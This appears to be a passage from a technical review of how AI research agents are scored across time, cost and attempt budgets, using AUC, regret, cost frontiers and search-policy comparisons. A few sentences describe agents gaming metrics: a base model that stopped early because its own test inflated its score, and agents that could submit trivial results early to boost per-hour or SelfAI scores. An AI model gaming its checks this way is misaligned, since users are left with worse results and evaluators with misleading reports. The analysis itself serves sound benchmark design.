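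When β is 1, the formula simplifies to S_max × t / (t + t_mid). Solving it for the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 at 2 and 12 hours gives a ceiling (S_max) of 54.8 and a t_mid of 0.81 hours. This calculation is simpler than ByteDance's own fit, but its predictions are within about 0.2 points of the other four published scores.

| Hours | Measured average | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
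| 6 | 48.1 | 48.3 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.7 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 |

On this curve, Opus reaches half its ceiling in about 49 minutes and 94% of it in 12 hours. Another 12 hours would add about 1.7 points. An evaluator can use such a curve to decide when running longer is no longer worthwhile. ByteDance also fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of each model's average to within one point.

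ByteDance derives the curve from a simple model of progress. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent already has. Each part already solved helps with the parts that remain, so progress is fast when there is plenty of both, and the rate is proportional to x(1 − x). Harder parts require much more searching, so ByteDance measures progress against the logarithm of time:

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

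The solution of this equation is the log-sigmoid curve. The fit is weak evidence for the theory because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line in the logarithm of time fit clearly worse, at 0.72. The data therefore show that average progress slows down in a regular way, but they don't determine which curve is right, and the curves can imply different ceilings.

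The average also doesn't show how scores change on each task. Single-task curves in *EdgeBench* have long flat stretches and sudden jumps, like the staircases that Zhao and colleagues collected, and the log-sigmoid fits better as more tasks are averaged. Suppose each task's score jumped once from zero to its final value, at a time that varied between tasks. If the final scores were equal, the average at any moment would be proportional to the share of tasks that had already jumped, and with enough tasks it would look smooth.

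The average gain is a poor guide to how much extra time will help someone with only one problem to solve. Opus gained 3.2 points on average between hours 6 and 12, but on a single task those six hours might bring no improvement or a large one.

In one *EdgeBench* run, a GPT-5.5 agent had 12 hours to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions, of which 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, and the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The largest jump came in the fifth hour, after the judge's feedback had shown that the agent's estimates of the speed and separation of the two black holes were the main weakness. The agent worked on that part alone, and its score there rose from 64 to 89 in 17 submissions.

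The five models in *EdgeBench* ranked the same by average score at 2 hours as at 12, unlike in *SciDesignBench*. The *EdgeBench* models were further apart, and any early reversal could have happened before the two-hour mark. An evaluator who wanted only that ranking could have stopped at two hours, and the 2,010 main runs would then have taken about 4,000 hours instead of 24,000.

The time limit also has to specify whether the agent gets one long run or several short ones. ByteDance tested Opus 4.8 both ways on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0, and the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. Building on earlier files and failures helped the agent more than six fresh starts did. A best-of-k score from short runs can therefore understate what the agent would achieve in one run of the same total length, at least on tasks where experience accumulates.

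A fixed time limit also allows more progress as models improve. ByteDance compared models on 18 tasks where their first attempts scored about the same and measured how much each gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### Agents that stop early

Agents often leave part of their budget unused, as AutoScientists did with GPT-6 Astra. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) look at such cases more closely in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on 2,852 records of long computer tasks. They then gave the original and the trained copy 12 hours on four tasks from RSI-Exam (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), which *RecurSciBench* (2026) describes as a test of iterative research and algorithm optimization. Each version had one run per task,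 and hidden tests scored its final submission from 0 to 100.

| Task | Base model: hours used | Base model: score | Trained model: hours used | Trained model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 3D scans of a scene | 0.20 | 21.93 | 12.00 | 48.96 |
| Estimating seabed friction from tides | 1.12 | 27.41 | 12.00 | 48.15 |
| Playing the number game 2048 | 1.28 | 37.54 | 12.00 | 45.25 |
| Routing a warehouse robot | 11.42 | 14.63 | 12.00 | 39.72 |

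On the scanning task, the base model stopped after 12 minutes, with time remaining, because a test it had written gave its result a misleadingly high score. The test compared the result with only one view of the scene, so the model could score well while missing every surface visible only from other angles. The trained model ran into a similar problem, but it recognized that its test rewarded copying one view and replaced the test.

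The gap on the robot task had a different cause. The base model used nearly all its time and found a solution that needed 286 button presses on average, close to the trained model's final 281. Later changes removed the part that shortened its programs, and it submitted a version that needed 466. Scoring its best candidate instead of its submission would have shown almost no gap.

Whether unused budget should count for or against an agent depends on how the user pays for it. If the user has reserved a machine for 12 hours, the remaining time has no other use, so stopping early can only lose points. If the user pays by the hour, stopping early saves money, and an agent that has reached the best possible score should stop.

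Dividing the score by the hours used is a bad way to credit an agent for saving time. On the scanning task, the base model earned about 110 points per hour and the trained model about 4, although the trained model's result was more than twice as good. An agent could raise its points per hour further by submitting a barely acceptable result after one minute.

The extra time per extra point is a more useful measure. On the scanning task, the trained model gained 27 more points than the base model and ran 11.8 hours longer, or about 26 minutes per extra point. On 2048, it gained 7.7 more points and ran 10.7 hours longer, or about 83 minutes per extra point. A user can decide whether a point is worth that much time. Because these figures compare two different models, they only roughly estimate what the base model would have gained by running longer.

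An evaluator can restart the agent each time it stops until the budget runs out, as ByteDance did automatically in the gravitational-wave run. The resulting score measures what the agent can do with the time, while a score without restarts also depends on how well the agent decides when to stop. A benchmark that reports both can show how many points the agent lost by stopping early.

### Plotting accuracy against cost

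A budget comparison can also cover many agents at once by plotting each agent's accuracy against its cost. Kapoor and colleagues made such plots for nine models on nine benchmarks, using 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. They drew a line, called the Pareto frontier, through the agents that give the best accuracy for the money.

Their frontier includes mixtures of agents. Suppose agent X gets 40% of tasks right for $10 and agent Y gets 60% right for $50. A user who sends three-quarters of the tasks to X and the rest to Y spends $20 on average and gets 45% right. An agent Z that costs $20 and gets 42% right therefore falls below the frontier, although neither X nor Y beats it on both cost and accuracy. This reasoning works for a large stream of tasks, but for one research project, mixing two agents just means picking one at random.

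The frontier also starts from zero cost and zero accuracy, since a user can always choose to run no agent. The agent with the most accuracy per dollar is therefore always on it, even if it fails most tasks. This helps explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models in the study, was on the frontier in seven of the nine benchmarks. An agent on the frontier is a sensible purchase at some budget, but that budget may be much smaller than the user's.

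The most expensive model was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. The scaffold also mattered. On a web-navigation benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, giving a model more reasoning did not raise its accuracy. These figures are for 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

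The unit used to measure cost can change which models are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in dollars and in three of eight when it was measured in tokens. It used tokens efficiently, but each token was expensive. Publishing both versions lets readers separate the agent's efficiency from the provider's current prices.

Each agent is one point on these plots, so they don't show what it would have achieved with half the money. For AI-scientist systems, an evaluator can instead plot each agent's best-so-far curve against money spent. The curves for runs A and B would then cross at $108, when B makes its ninth attempt.

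### Matching resources and reporting each cost

*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) defines the efficiency of a discovery system as its externally validated progress divided by its total cost. It recommends reporting each part of the cost separately, because computing, money, human time and risk are not interchangeable. The total also includes simulator runs, physical experiments and repeating an experiment to confirm its result. The paper warns that a system can appear to have a low cost if it picks trivial questions or abandons difficult ones. A score per hour has the same weakness.

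Their second recommendation is to give competing systems the same resources and to report separately any gain from extra resources. They offer these as design principles and have not tested them in a controlled comparison. The published results on MLE-bench show why the principles matter. The table in which Chen, Peng and colleagues compare their agent with earlier ones includes runs of 12, 24 and 48 hours on processors of different speeds. With 24 hours and the same language model, MARS earned medals in 56.0% of competitions on one A100 processor, and a version called MARS+ earned them in 62.7% on two faster H100 processors. That 6.7-point gap is larger than the 5.3 points that Pro² Agent gained from twice the time, although MARS+ may differ from MARS in other ways too.

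Chen, Peng and colleagues describe that table as context rather than a controlled comparison, and ran matched tests on 22 of the competitions. Their full system earned medals in 89.4% of them. A version that recorded only its code, with no running account of what was limiting its performance, earned medals in 56.1%. Both versions had the same models, tools and 24 hours, so these tests are much better evidence than the table that the design helps.

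Evaluators can rarely match every resource at once. Suppose ten attempts cost $200 with agent A's model and $20 with agent B's. If both agents get $200 of model spending instead of ten attempts, B can make ten times as many attempts as A. The evaluator has to choose which resource to match, preferably the one the user will run short of first, and record how much of the others each agent used.

Some resources are used before the run starts. Van Dijk and Vrkic trained a small model to improve drug molecules by having it propose designs and rewarding those that did well in a simulator. Its success rate without any feedback during the test rose from 30% to 41%. The best result came after 700 training steps, each testing at least 32 designs, so training used at least 22,400 simulator runs. These took little time because each run takes less than a millisecond. With a slow simulator or real experiments,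 an evaluator who counted only the resources used during the test would leave out most of what the result required. If the model will go on to design thousands of molecules, the resources used in training can be divided among them, so the evaluator also has to state how many uses it assumes.

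## Scoring the whole run: area under the curve and its alternatives

Once an evaluator has set a budget, a run's best-so-far curve can become a single trajectory score. The most common one is the area under the curve, or AUC. Yang and Cao define it as the average height of the curve over a budget of N attempts:

AUC = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)) / N

For run A, the heights are 0.3, 0.6 and then eight values of 0.7. They add up to 6.5, so the AUC over ten attempts is 0.65. Run B's heights add up to 4.0, so its AUC is 0.40, although its final score is higher (0.8 versus 0.7).

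Dividing the AUC by the final score gives the convergence ratio, which is 0.65 / 0.7 = 0.93 for A and 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.50 for B. The ratio is meant to separate how quickly a run improves from how high it scores, and a value of 1 means that the run reached its peak on the first attempt. A run that scores 0.2 on its first attempt and never improves has a ratio of 1, so the ratio is only informative alongside the final score.

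The AUC equals the final score multiplied by the convergence ratio. Yang and Cao use it as their measure of efficiency, but a system can raise its AUC either by reaching the same result sooner or by reaching a better result at the same pace.

If an agent stops early, the evaluator has to fill in the rest of the curve. The sensible choice is to carry the best score forward, since the user still has that result. If A had stopped after its third attempt, its AUC over ten attempts would still be 0.65. Averaging over only the three attempts it made would give 0.53, which penalizes A for stopping at the right time. But carrying the score forward gives A no credit for the seven attempts it saved, so the evaluator has to report them separately.

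### A run stopped at a random moment

Suppose a run is equally likely to end after any of its N attempts, because the money runs out or someone needs the machine. The user then receives each of R(1), R(2), ..., R(N) with probability 1/N. The expected result is therefore the AUC, which is 0.65 for run A and 0.40 for run B.

The AUC also measures how far a run falls short of the best possible score, R*. After n attempts the shortfall is R* − R(n), which researchers call simple regret. Because R* is the same at every attempt, the average shortfall is

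(1/N) × Σ (R* − R(n)) = R* − AUC

If the best possible score is 1, the average shortfall, or average simple regret, is 0.35 for A and 0.60 for B. On a single task, ranking runs by AUC always gives the same order as ranking them by average simple regret. Nobody knows the best possible score, R*, for an open problem, so Yang and Cao use the highest score that any system has reached on the task. A run's measured regret therefore changes when a new system sets a record, while its AUC doesn't.

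Cumulative regret adds up the shortfall of every attempt, Σ (R* − rₙ), instead of the shortfall of the best result so far. It is 4.2 and 6.3 for the two runs. If A's seventh attempt had scored 0.0 instead of 0.4, its cumulative regret would have risen to 4.6, but its AUC would have stayed at 0.65.

Cumulative regret is the right measure when every attempt has consequences, as in a medical trial where a poor treatment harms the patient who receives it. In a search for a faster program, a bad attempt uses only time and money, which the budget already covers. Penalizing its low score as well would discourage the system from trying unlikely ideas.

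### From anytime algorithms to molecular design

Computer scientists judged searches this way long before language models. An anytime algorithm can trade computing time for the quality of its answer. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control such algorithms in settings like robot navigation and real-time diagnosis, where finding the best answer takes too long or isn't worth the resources.

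*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes interruptible algorithms, which can return an answer at any time, from contract algorithms, which must know their running time in advance. Reading the AUC as the expected result of stopping a run at a random time makes sense for an interruptible algorithm. But an AI-scientist system that knows its budget is partly a contract algorithm. For example, the agent that searched a laboratory plate changed its method when it had fewer injections.

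An AUC from one long run can penalize a system for planning around the budget it was given. An evaluator who wants to measure how well a system handles interruptions should tell it that the run may end at any time.

Running a contract algorithm repeatedly with longer and longer limits makes it interruptible, but uses many extra attempts. With limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 attempts, a user who interrupts just before the fourth run finishes has used nearly 15 attempts and has only the result of the 4-attempt run. If the doubling continues, in the worst case the user gets the result of a run about a quarter as long as the total time spent.

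The AUC became a standard score in molecular design, where algorithms propose molecules and an oracle (a program or experiment) scores them. In *Sample Efficiency Matters*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2022) found that most papers did not report how many molecules an algorithm had tested, even though the number varied by orders of magnitude. They gave 25 algorithms the same 10,000 oracle calls on each of 23 tasks and ran each algorithm five times. Their main score was the AUC of the average score of the ten best molecules found so far, summed over the tasks, for a maximum of 23.

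REINVENT, an algorithm from 2017, came first with 14.2, and Graph GA, from 2019, came second with 13.8. Many newer methods did worse. Except on a few easy tasks, no algorithm found a solution within hundreds of calls, about as many as a laboratory could afford. The choice of score also affected the ranking, as one algorithm came second by its best final molecule but fifth by the AUC for that molecule.

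Recent studies adapt the AUC to their own settings:

- Muthyala, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, start every algorithm from the same 20 molecules and compute the AUC only over the 980 evaluations that follow, so the shared start does not affect the score.
- *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) computes one AUC for the best result so far and another for the share of the dataset's top 2% that the model has found. It rescales both so that random choice scores 0 and the best statistical model scores 1.
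- *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) has 16 new candidate experiments arrive in each of eight rounds. Even a perfect chooser cannot pick a candidate before it arrives, so the study plots the curve of such a chooser as the upper limit.
- *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) plots the average best-so-far score against hours, and next to it the share of matched runs in which its system is ahead. An average can be high because of a few large wins, and the share shows whether the lead is broader than that.

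### How the budget changes the area

Suppose runs A and B continue past attempt 10 without improving. After N attempts, A's heights sum to 6.5 + 0.7 × (N − 10) and B's sum to 4.0 + 0.8 × (N − 10). The two sums are equal when 2.5 = 0.1 × (N − 10), which gives N = 35.

| Budget N | AUC of A | AUC of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.400 |
| 20 | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| 35 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
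| 100 | 0.695 | 0.760 |

Neither run improves after attempt 10, but B's AUC still overtakes A's as N grows. Once a curve is flat, its AUC is the final score minus D/N, where D is the total amount by which earlier attempts fell below the final score. D is 0.5 for A and 4.0 for B. A larger N shrinks D/N, so the AUC approaches the final score. The convergence ratio approaches 1 for the same reason, and B's is already 0.95 at N = 100. With a very large budget, AUC therefore measures little more than the final score.

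Krüger, Hunklinger and colleagues (2026) give a real example with SEISMO, a language-model agent that designs one molecule at a time and reads its score before proposing the next. They ran it for 50 calls on Gao and colleagues' 23 tasks. To compare it with older algorithms that had 10,000 calls, they held its score flat after the 50th call.

| System | AUC over 50 calls | AUC over 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
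| SEISMO | 18.12 | 18.95 |
| SEISMO without a task description | 8.50 | 10.44 |
| REINVENT | 7.06 | 14.74 |

When SEISMO is given a task description, its lead over REINVENT falls from 2.6-fold at 50 calls to 1.3-fold at 10,000. Without the description, SEISMO leads at 50 calls but trails at 10,000. The description is a large advantage because on some tasks it names the molecule to find.

The 50-call budget favors SEISMO, and the 10,000-call budget favors REINVENT. With its default settings, REINVENT scores 64 molecules before it learns anything, so over 50 calls its AUC measures only the quality of its starting molecules. Over 10,000 calls, the first 50 make up 0.5% of the budget, so SEISMO's speed hardly affects its AUC. Holding SEISMO's score flat probably also understates what it could do, since in a longer run on another task it found its best molecule on call 119. Evaluators should choose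 the AUC budget before seeing the curves, and it should be a number of calls that a user could realistically make.

### Attempts to a threshold

If a user needs a particular score, the number of attempts to reach that score is more useful than the area under the curve. This count is also easy to explain, but the ranking depends on the threshold, because A is the first to reach 0.6 and only B reaches 0.8.

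The AUC is an average over all possible thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 1, it equals the share of the budget that a run spends at or above a threshold, averaged over every threshold on the scale. Run A is at or above thresholds up to 0.3 for all ten attempts, at or above those between 0.3 and 0.6 for nine, and at or above those between 0.6 and 0.7 for eight:

(0.3 × 1.0) + (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.65

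Raising a score from 0.0 to 0.1 therefore counts as much as raising it from 0.7 to 0.8, even if the user has no use for anything below 0.7.

Runs that never reach the threshold are a problem for this measure. One of Krüger and colleagues' tasks was to find a molecule similar to quercetin that improved on its poor drug-like properties. SEISMO reached the target score in an average of 4.6 calls with full explanations of each score and 14.2 calls without explanations. The same kind of language model, proposing 50 molecules with no feedback, reached the target in only one of five runs, at call 26.

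The figure of 26 leaves out the four failures. A fairer estimate divides all the calls by the number of successes, which gives (26 + 4 × 50) / 1 = 226 calls per success. One success is too few for a precise estimate, but 226 gives a much better idea of the gap than 26.

Krüger and colleagues also used a threshold to compare budgets on 20 other molecule-design problems. They measured how many calls three older algorithms needed to match the average score that SEISMO reached in 50 calls. The older algorithms failed to match it within 10,000 calls in 27% of runs, and in the rest they needed more than 4,000 on average. Publishing the failure rate along with the average avoids the problem with the figure of 26. But the threshold was a level SEISMO was known to reach, and an easier target might have given a smaller gap.

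### Time to the best result

The time to the best result is the attempt on which a run set its last record, attempt 3 for A and attempt 9 for B. A small number can mean that the search was efficient or that the run failed to improve after an early attempt.

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents, all using GPT-5.4, on 18 machine-learning tasks. Each agent had 100 attempts and three runs per task. The final improvement in the table is the gain over the starting program on a hidden test, as a share of the metric's full range.

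| Agent | Final improvement | First attempt to beat the starting program | Attempt with the best result | Share of the gain made in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 16.5 | 74.2 | 30% |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 9.2 | 91.2 | 19% |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 10.6 | 79.1 | 12% |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 15.1 | 70.9 | 22% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 12.8 | 48.7 | 11% |
| AIRA | 0.132 | 15.6 | 71.8 | 32% |

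AI Scientist v1 ranks as the most efficient system by time to the best result because it stopped improving about halfway through, yet it tied for the lowest final improvement. Autoresearch ranks as the least efficient because it kept finding small gains almost to the end. Across all 324 runs, time to the best result had almost no correlation with final improvement (0.10).

The time to the first improvement was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.29, so runs that beat the starting program sooner tended to finish higher. This metric is undefined for a run that never improves. It also doesn't account for the size of the improvement, so an agent could do well on it by making one trivial change.

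### The average of the ten best candidates

Gao and colleagues track the ten best molecules because a drug project needs several candidates to take into later stages, where some will fail. Averaging their scores also reduces the effect of a single lucky score.

The choice of AUC can change which algorithm ranks first on a task. In Muthyala and colleagues' comparison, their new algorithm, TRACE, had the highest ten-best AUC on all six tasks. Another algorithm had a slightly higher AUC for the single best molecule on one task, which scores molecules by their predicted activity against a disease target.

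Runs A and B are too short for a ten-best average, but a three-best average works the same way. A's three best attempts all scored 0.7. B's scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which also average 0.7, so the runs tie even though B has the higher final score. The tie is reasonable if A's three results are different solutions. If they are small variations on one idea, a flaw in that idea would undermine all three, and A's average overstates how many real options the user has. An evaluator who uses this measure needs a rule for when two candidates count as different.

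### SelfAI's four measures

None of these measures rewards an agent for stopping at the right time. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose two that do in *SelfAI*. SelfAI is a language-model system that suggests experiments, reads the results and decides when to stop. Its benchmark has 12 tasks, from predicting house prices to drug discovery, built from experiments that researchers had already run. On the house-price task, nearly every method ended with a best score of about 0.841, but some took much longer to stop.

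Let m be the number of the trial that gave the best result, n the trial at which the system stopped, and M the number of completed trials for the task. M has to mean the trials recorded in the task's dataset, because if it meant the system's own trials, the time to stop would always be 1. The time to best and time to stop are

t_best = m / M

t_stop = n / M

The gain is the best value found, v*, placed on a scale from the task's worst value to its best:

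Gain = (v* − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

Score combines the three, and the benchmark averages it over tasks:

Score = Gain × (1 − (t_best + t_stop) / 2)

Score penalizes the use of trials heavily. Suppose runs A and B are on a task with ten recorded trials and values from 0 to 1. A found its best result on trial 3 and stopped on trial 10, so its Score is 0.7 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.245. B found a better result, but its Score is only 0.8 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.04. An agent that stopped after A's first attempt, which had a value of 0.3, would get 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.27, more than either full run. Score is therefore a risky target for an agent that can choose when to stop.

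The fourth measure is the area under the performance-diversity curve, AUP_D, which Wu and colleagues designed to show how broadly a system explored. They want it to be low. Where higher values are better, each trial k gets a ratio r_k = v_max / v_k, so the best possible trial has a ratio of 1 and a trial half as good has a ratio of 2. ρ(τ) is the number of trials with a ratio of at least τ. The rest of the calculation is

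Area = ∫ ρ(τ) dτ

G = (1 / Area) × ∫ τ ρ(τ) dτ

S = ∫ (τ / G)³ ρ(τ) dτ

z = 1 − (S − S_base) / S_base

S′ = (tanh(z) + 1) / 2

AUP_D = Area / S′

The integrals cover the range of ratios in the run. G is the center of the curve, S measures how lopsided it is, and S_base is the value of S for grid search, which works through a fixed list of settings. The last steps turn S into a number between 0 and 1.

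Wu and colleagues intend the adjustment to reward systems that find good settings early, but shuffling a run's trials leaves its AUP_D unchanged because the formulas do not use their order. The measure also compares only scores, not settings, so ten different experiments with the same score count the same as one experiment repeated ten times.

A low AUP_D also means opposite things depending on whether higher or lower values are better. When higher values are better, poor trials enlarge the area. When lower values are better, the ratio becomes v_k / v_min and ρ(τ) counts the trials with a ratio of at most τ, so good trials enlarge it. The time to best and the time to stop are simpler and easier to interpret, as long as the evaluator publishes the gain next to them.

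### Safe early gains and slow breakthroughs

One objection to the AUC is that it favors safe early gains over slow breakthroughs. Suppose run C scores 0.1 for 80 attempts and then 1.0 for the last 20, while run D scores 0.5 on its first attempt and never improves. Over 100 attempts, C's AUC is 0.28 and D's is 0.50. Only C solved the problem, but it would have needed its breakthrough by attempt 56 to get a higher AUC than D.

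D really is the better choice for someone whose run might end at any moment. For someone who is sure to finish all 100 attempts, C is better, and the final score shows it. Most users are somewhere in between. If p is the probability that a run will use its whole budget, and otherwise it stops at a random attempt, the expected result is

p × final score + (1 − p) × AUC

For runs A and B over ten attempts, B is the better choice under this formula only when p is above 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71%, which means the chance of an interruption is below about 29%.

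The staircase curves that Zhao and colleagues collected show that real runs contain late jumps. In FML-bench, AI Scientist v2 was the slowest of the six agents to beat the starting program. It still had the highest final improvement, though it came third by AUC. AIRA also started slowly and made a similar share of its gain in the second half of the run, but it finished joint last. A slow start alone therefore doesn't indicate that a breakthrough is coming.

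Zou, Lam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between AUC and final improvement. They acknowledge that some correlation is built in, because the final score is the last point on the curve, but argue that this overlap cannot explain all of it. Differences between tasks also contribute. On a task about making a model forget data, all six agents averaged between 0.79 and 0.97, while on one about private training none averaged more than 0.06. Runs on the first task will generally have a higher AUC and final improvement than runs on the second, whichever agent made them. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that early gains lead to good final results.

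Yang and Cao accept that a method with a late breakthrough can have the best final score and a poor AUC, and they recommend reporting both. That works well for evaluation, but they also propose the AUC as the main target for improving a search policy. The objection is stronger there, because developers who tune for the AUC will tend to keep policies that gain early. Autoresearch, which always builds on its best result, had the highest AUC in FML-bench. When Zou, Lam and colleagues later divided the tasks by how often changes helped, it ranked first where improvements were common but only sixth of seven agents where they were rare. One of the seven agents was their own, which starts like Autoresearch and explores more widely once progress stalls.

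Yang and Cao add that fast progress within one space of solutions doesn't help if the best solution lies outside it. A high AUC can't show whether a system is limited in this way, and neither can a final score, unless another system has already done better.

Runs with the same final score and AUC can also progress differently. A run that scores 0 for five attempts and 0.8 for the next five has a final score of 0.8 and an AUC of 0.40, the same as run B. But after five attempts, run B has reached 0.3 and the other run is still at 0. Publishing the full curve shows these differences and lets readers compute the AUC for their own budget.

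## When final scores and whole-run scores disagree

One run can have the higher final score and another the higher AUC only if their best-so-far curves cross, because a run that is ahead after every attempt has both the higher average and the higher end point. The two measures rank runs A and B differently because B overtakes A on its ninth attempt. When two runs finish with the same score, their AUCs can still differ.

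How often real curves cross depends on the task and the search. Yang and Cao tested this by changing only the search policy while keeping the model, verifier and budget fixed.

### Four search policies on twelve tasks

They used 12 AutoLab tasks in which the goal is a faster program, such as one that blurs an image or encrypts data. They ran greedy, beam, tree and evolutionary search three times each on every task, with 500 attempts per run, for 72,000 attempts in all. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote each proposal in a single reply after seeing the task and earlier results, and could not run anything before submitting. Each method kept up to 64 candidates at a time, so greedy search here means 64 separate chains, each improving its own best program.

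No policy was the most efficient on every task. On hash_join (a database operation) and fft_rust (a signal-processing routine), all four reached about the same level almost immediately. On harder tasks, such as regex_engine and bvh_raytracer, the policies' results differed widely. Beam search often improved fastest at first, but tree and evolutionary search often caught up or passed it later.

Final and whole-run scores clearly disagree on the encryption task, aes128_ctr. Greedy search reached the highest final score after a long series of refinements, while beam search improved faster and was more efficient.

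Across the 48 pairings of a task and a policy, the final score and the convergence ratio had a correlation of only 0.40, so the final score accounts for about 16% of the variation in how early a policy reached it. Yang and Cao take this as evidence that quality and efficiency are distinct.

The final score is one of the two factors that make up the AUC, so final score and AUC can be strongly correlated even though the correlation between the factors is only 0.40. If the factors vary by similar proportions, that 0.40 implies a correlation of about 0.84 between final score and AUC, close to the 0.78 that Zou, Lam and colleagues measured in FML-bench. The 0.40 also combines easy and hard tasks, so it partly reflects differences between tasks. It doesn't show how often the two measures rank two policies differently on the same task, which someone choosing a policy needs to know.

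### Why beam search starts fast

Beam search begins with the starting program. It generates three edited versions, then three edits of each of those, and so on. Once a layer has more than 64 candidates, it keeps only the best 64. The first four layers take 3, 9, 27 and 81 attempts, so after 120 attempts the search has made four successive generations of edits. With the same 120 attempts, 64 greedy chains get one or two edits each. When later improvements build on earlier ones, beam search finds them sooner.

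This advantage runs out because each new generation takes 192 attempts once a layer is 64 wide, while a round of greedy search always takes 64. The table shows how many attempts each policy needs to stack a given number of edits if every greedy edit is an improvement.

| Edits stacked | Beam search | 64 greedy chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 |
| 2 | 12 | 128 |
| 4 | 120 | 256 |
| 5 | 312 | 320 |
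| 6 | 504 | 384 |
| 7 | 696 | 448 |

Real greedy chains fall behind these figures because many edits fail. But on a task where small refinements usually work, a greedy chain can finish its 500 attempts with more edits than a beam. That fits the encryption task result but doesn't prove that depth was the cause. The ranking also depends on the budget. With 120 attempts, beam search would have had a large lead in depth, and with 700 it would have had none.

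### Why evolutionary search survives crashes

Evolutionary search did best on bvh_raytracer and regex_engine, where edits often produced programs that crashed. Yang and Cao argue this is because keeping a population protects the search from such failures.

If 90% of edits crashed, for example, a greedy chain with eight attempts would have a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of never producing a working change, and about 28 of the 64 chains would end where they began. A chain that does find a working improvement can't pass it to the others, because the chains are separate. Evolutionary search picks parents by tournament, comparing a few members of the population and editing the best one, so one good program can become the parent of many later attempts.

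Beam search is vulnerable in a different way, because it starts with only three edits. At the same crash rate, there is a 73% chance that all three fail. This narrow start makes beam search fast on easy tasks, but when crashes are this common, it leaves the next layer very little to build on.

### A policy that moves its budget during the run

Crash rates and the value of small refinements become visible only once a run is under way. Yang and Cao therefore designed a fifth policy, fluid search, that starts with many greedy chains and keeps shifting attempts toward the ones that are doing well. Before each attempt, it computes a priority for every chain k:

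U_k = ρ_k + w·q_k + c·√(ln(n + 1) / (n_k + 1))

Here ρ_k is the share of the chain's last five attempts that improved its best program, and it starts at ½ for an untried chain. The term q_k is the chain's best score divided by the best score in the whole run. The last term is a bonus for neglected chains, where n_k is the number of attempts the chain has had and n is the total for all chains. Yang and Cao set w to 1 and c to ½.

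Three invented chains after 200 attempts show how the parts trade off.

| Chain | ρ_k | q_k | Attempts so far | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, no longer improving | 0.0 | 1.0 | 30 | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| Behind, still improving | 0.4 | 0.7 | 12 | 0.32 | 1.42 |
| Behind, rarely tried | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.47 | 1.07 |

The next attempt goes to the second chain, although its best program is 30% worse than the leader's. If, two attempts later, only one of its last five attempts is an improvement, its priority drops to about 1.20 and the leader moves ahead of it. The rarely tried chain's priority rises slowly as the total number of attempts grows, so every chain eventually gets another attempt. Until some program beats the starting one, q_k is zero for every chain, and priority depends only on recent improvement and the bonus.

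The full policy adds five mechanisms, and Yang and Cao based several of them on what had worked for the fixed policies:

- It uses only 16 chains for the first 150 attempts, which gives each about nine attempts instead of two and copies beam search's early depth.
- An archive keeps distinct good programs from the whole run, as an evolutionary population does.
- A chain that keeps crashing or stops improving restarts, usually from a strong program in the archive that few chains have used. The chain with the best program never restarts.
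- A chain may keep editing a crashed program for a few attempts with the error message in view, in case the fault is easy to repair.
- If two chains stay on the same program over several checks, one of them restarts.

To compare policies across tasks, Yang and Cao divided each AUC by the task's ceiling, R*, the best score any policy reached on that task in any run. Fluid search averaged 0.780 on this scale. Beam search, the best fixed policy, averaged 0.718, and an oracle that used the best fixed policy for each task averaged 0.784. Fluid search matched beam search early on, then steadily widened its lead.

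The oracle chose its policy for each task after seeing the same runs that produced its score. With three runs per policy, some of those choices were lucky, so a real expert who knew the tasks in advance would probably score a little below 0.784. The comparison with the oracle therefore slightly understates how well fluid search did. Fluid search's own score is probably slightly too high, though, because Yang and Cao designed it after studying how the other four policies behaved on these 12 tasks, then tested it on the same tasks and seeds. Testing it on new tasks would show how much of the gain carries over.

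### Adaptive budgets with other models and full agents

Gupta and colleagues tested a similar idea with final scores as the target. They used the recorded runs of their 30 harnesses to simulate different ways of dividing five full runs' worth of compute among them. The best schedule started 12 harnesses and kept the top five after a quarter of a run, the top two after half and the top one after three-quarters. It used 12 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 20 quarter-runs, or five full runs.

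That schedule averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for the best of five plain greedy runs and 84.54% for five different harnesses with no pruning. The gain is consistent but small, and on one pairing the greedy runs scored nearly four points higher.

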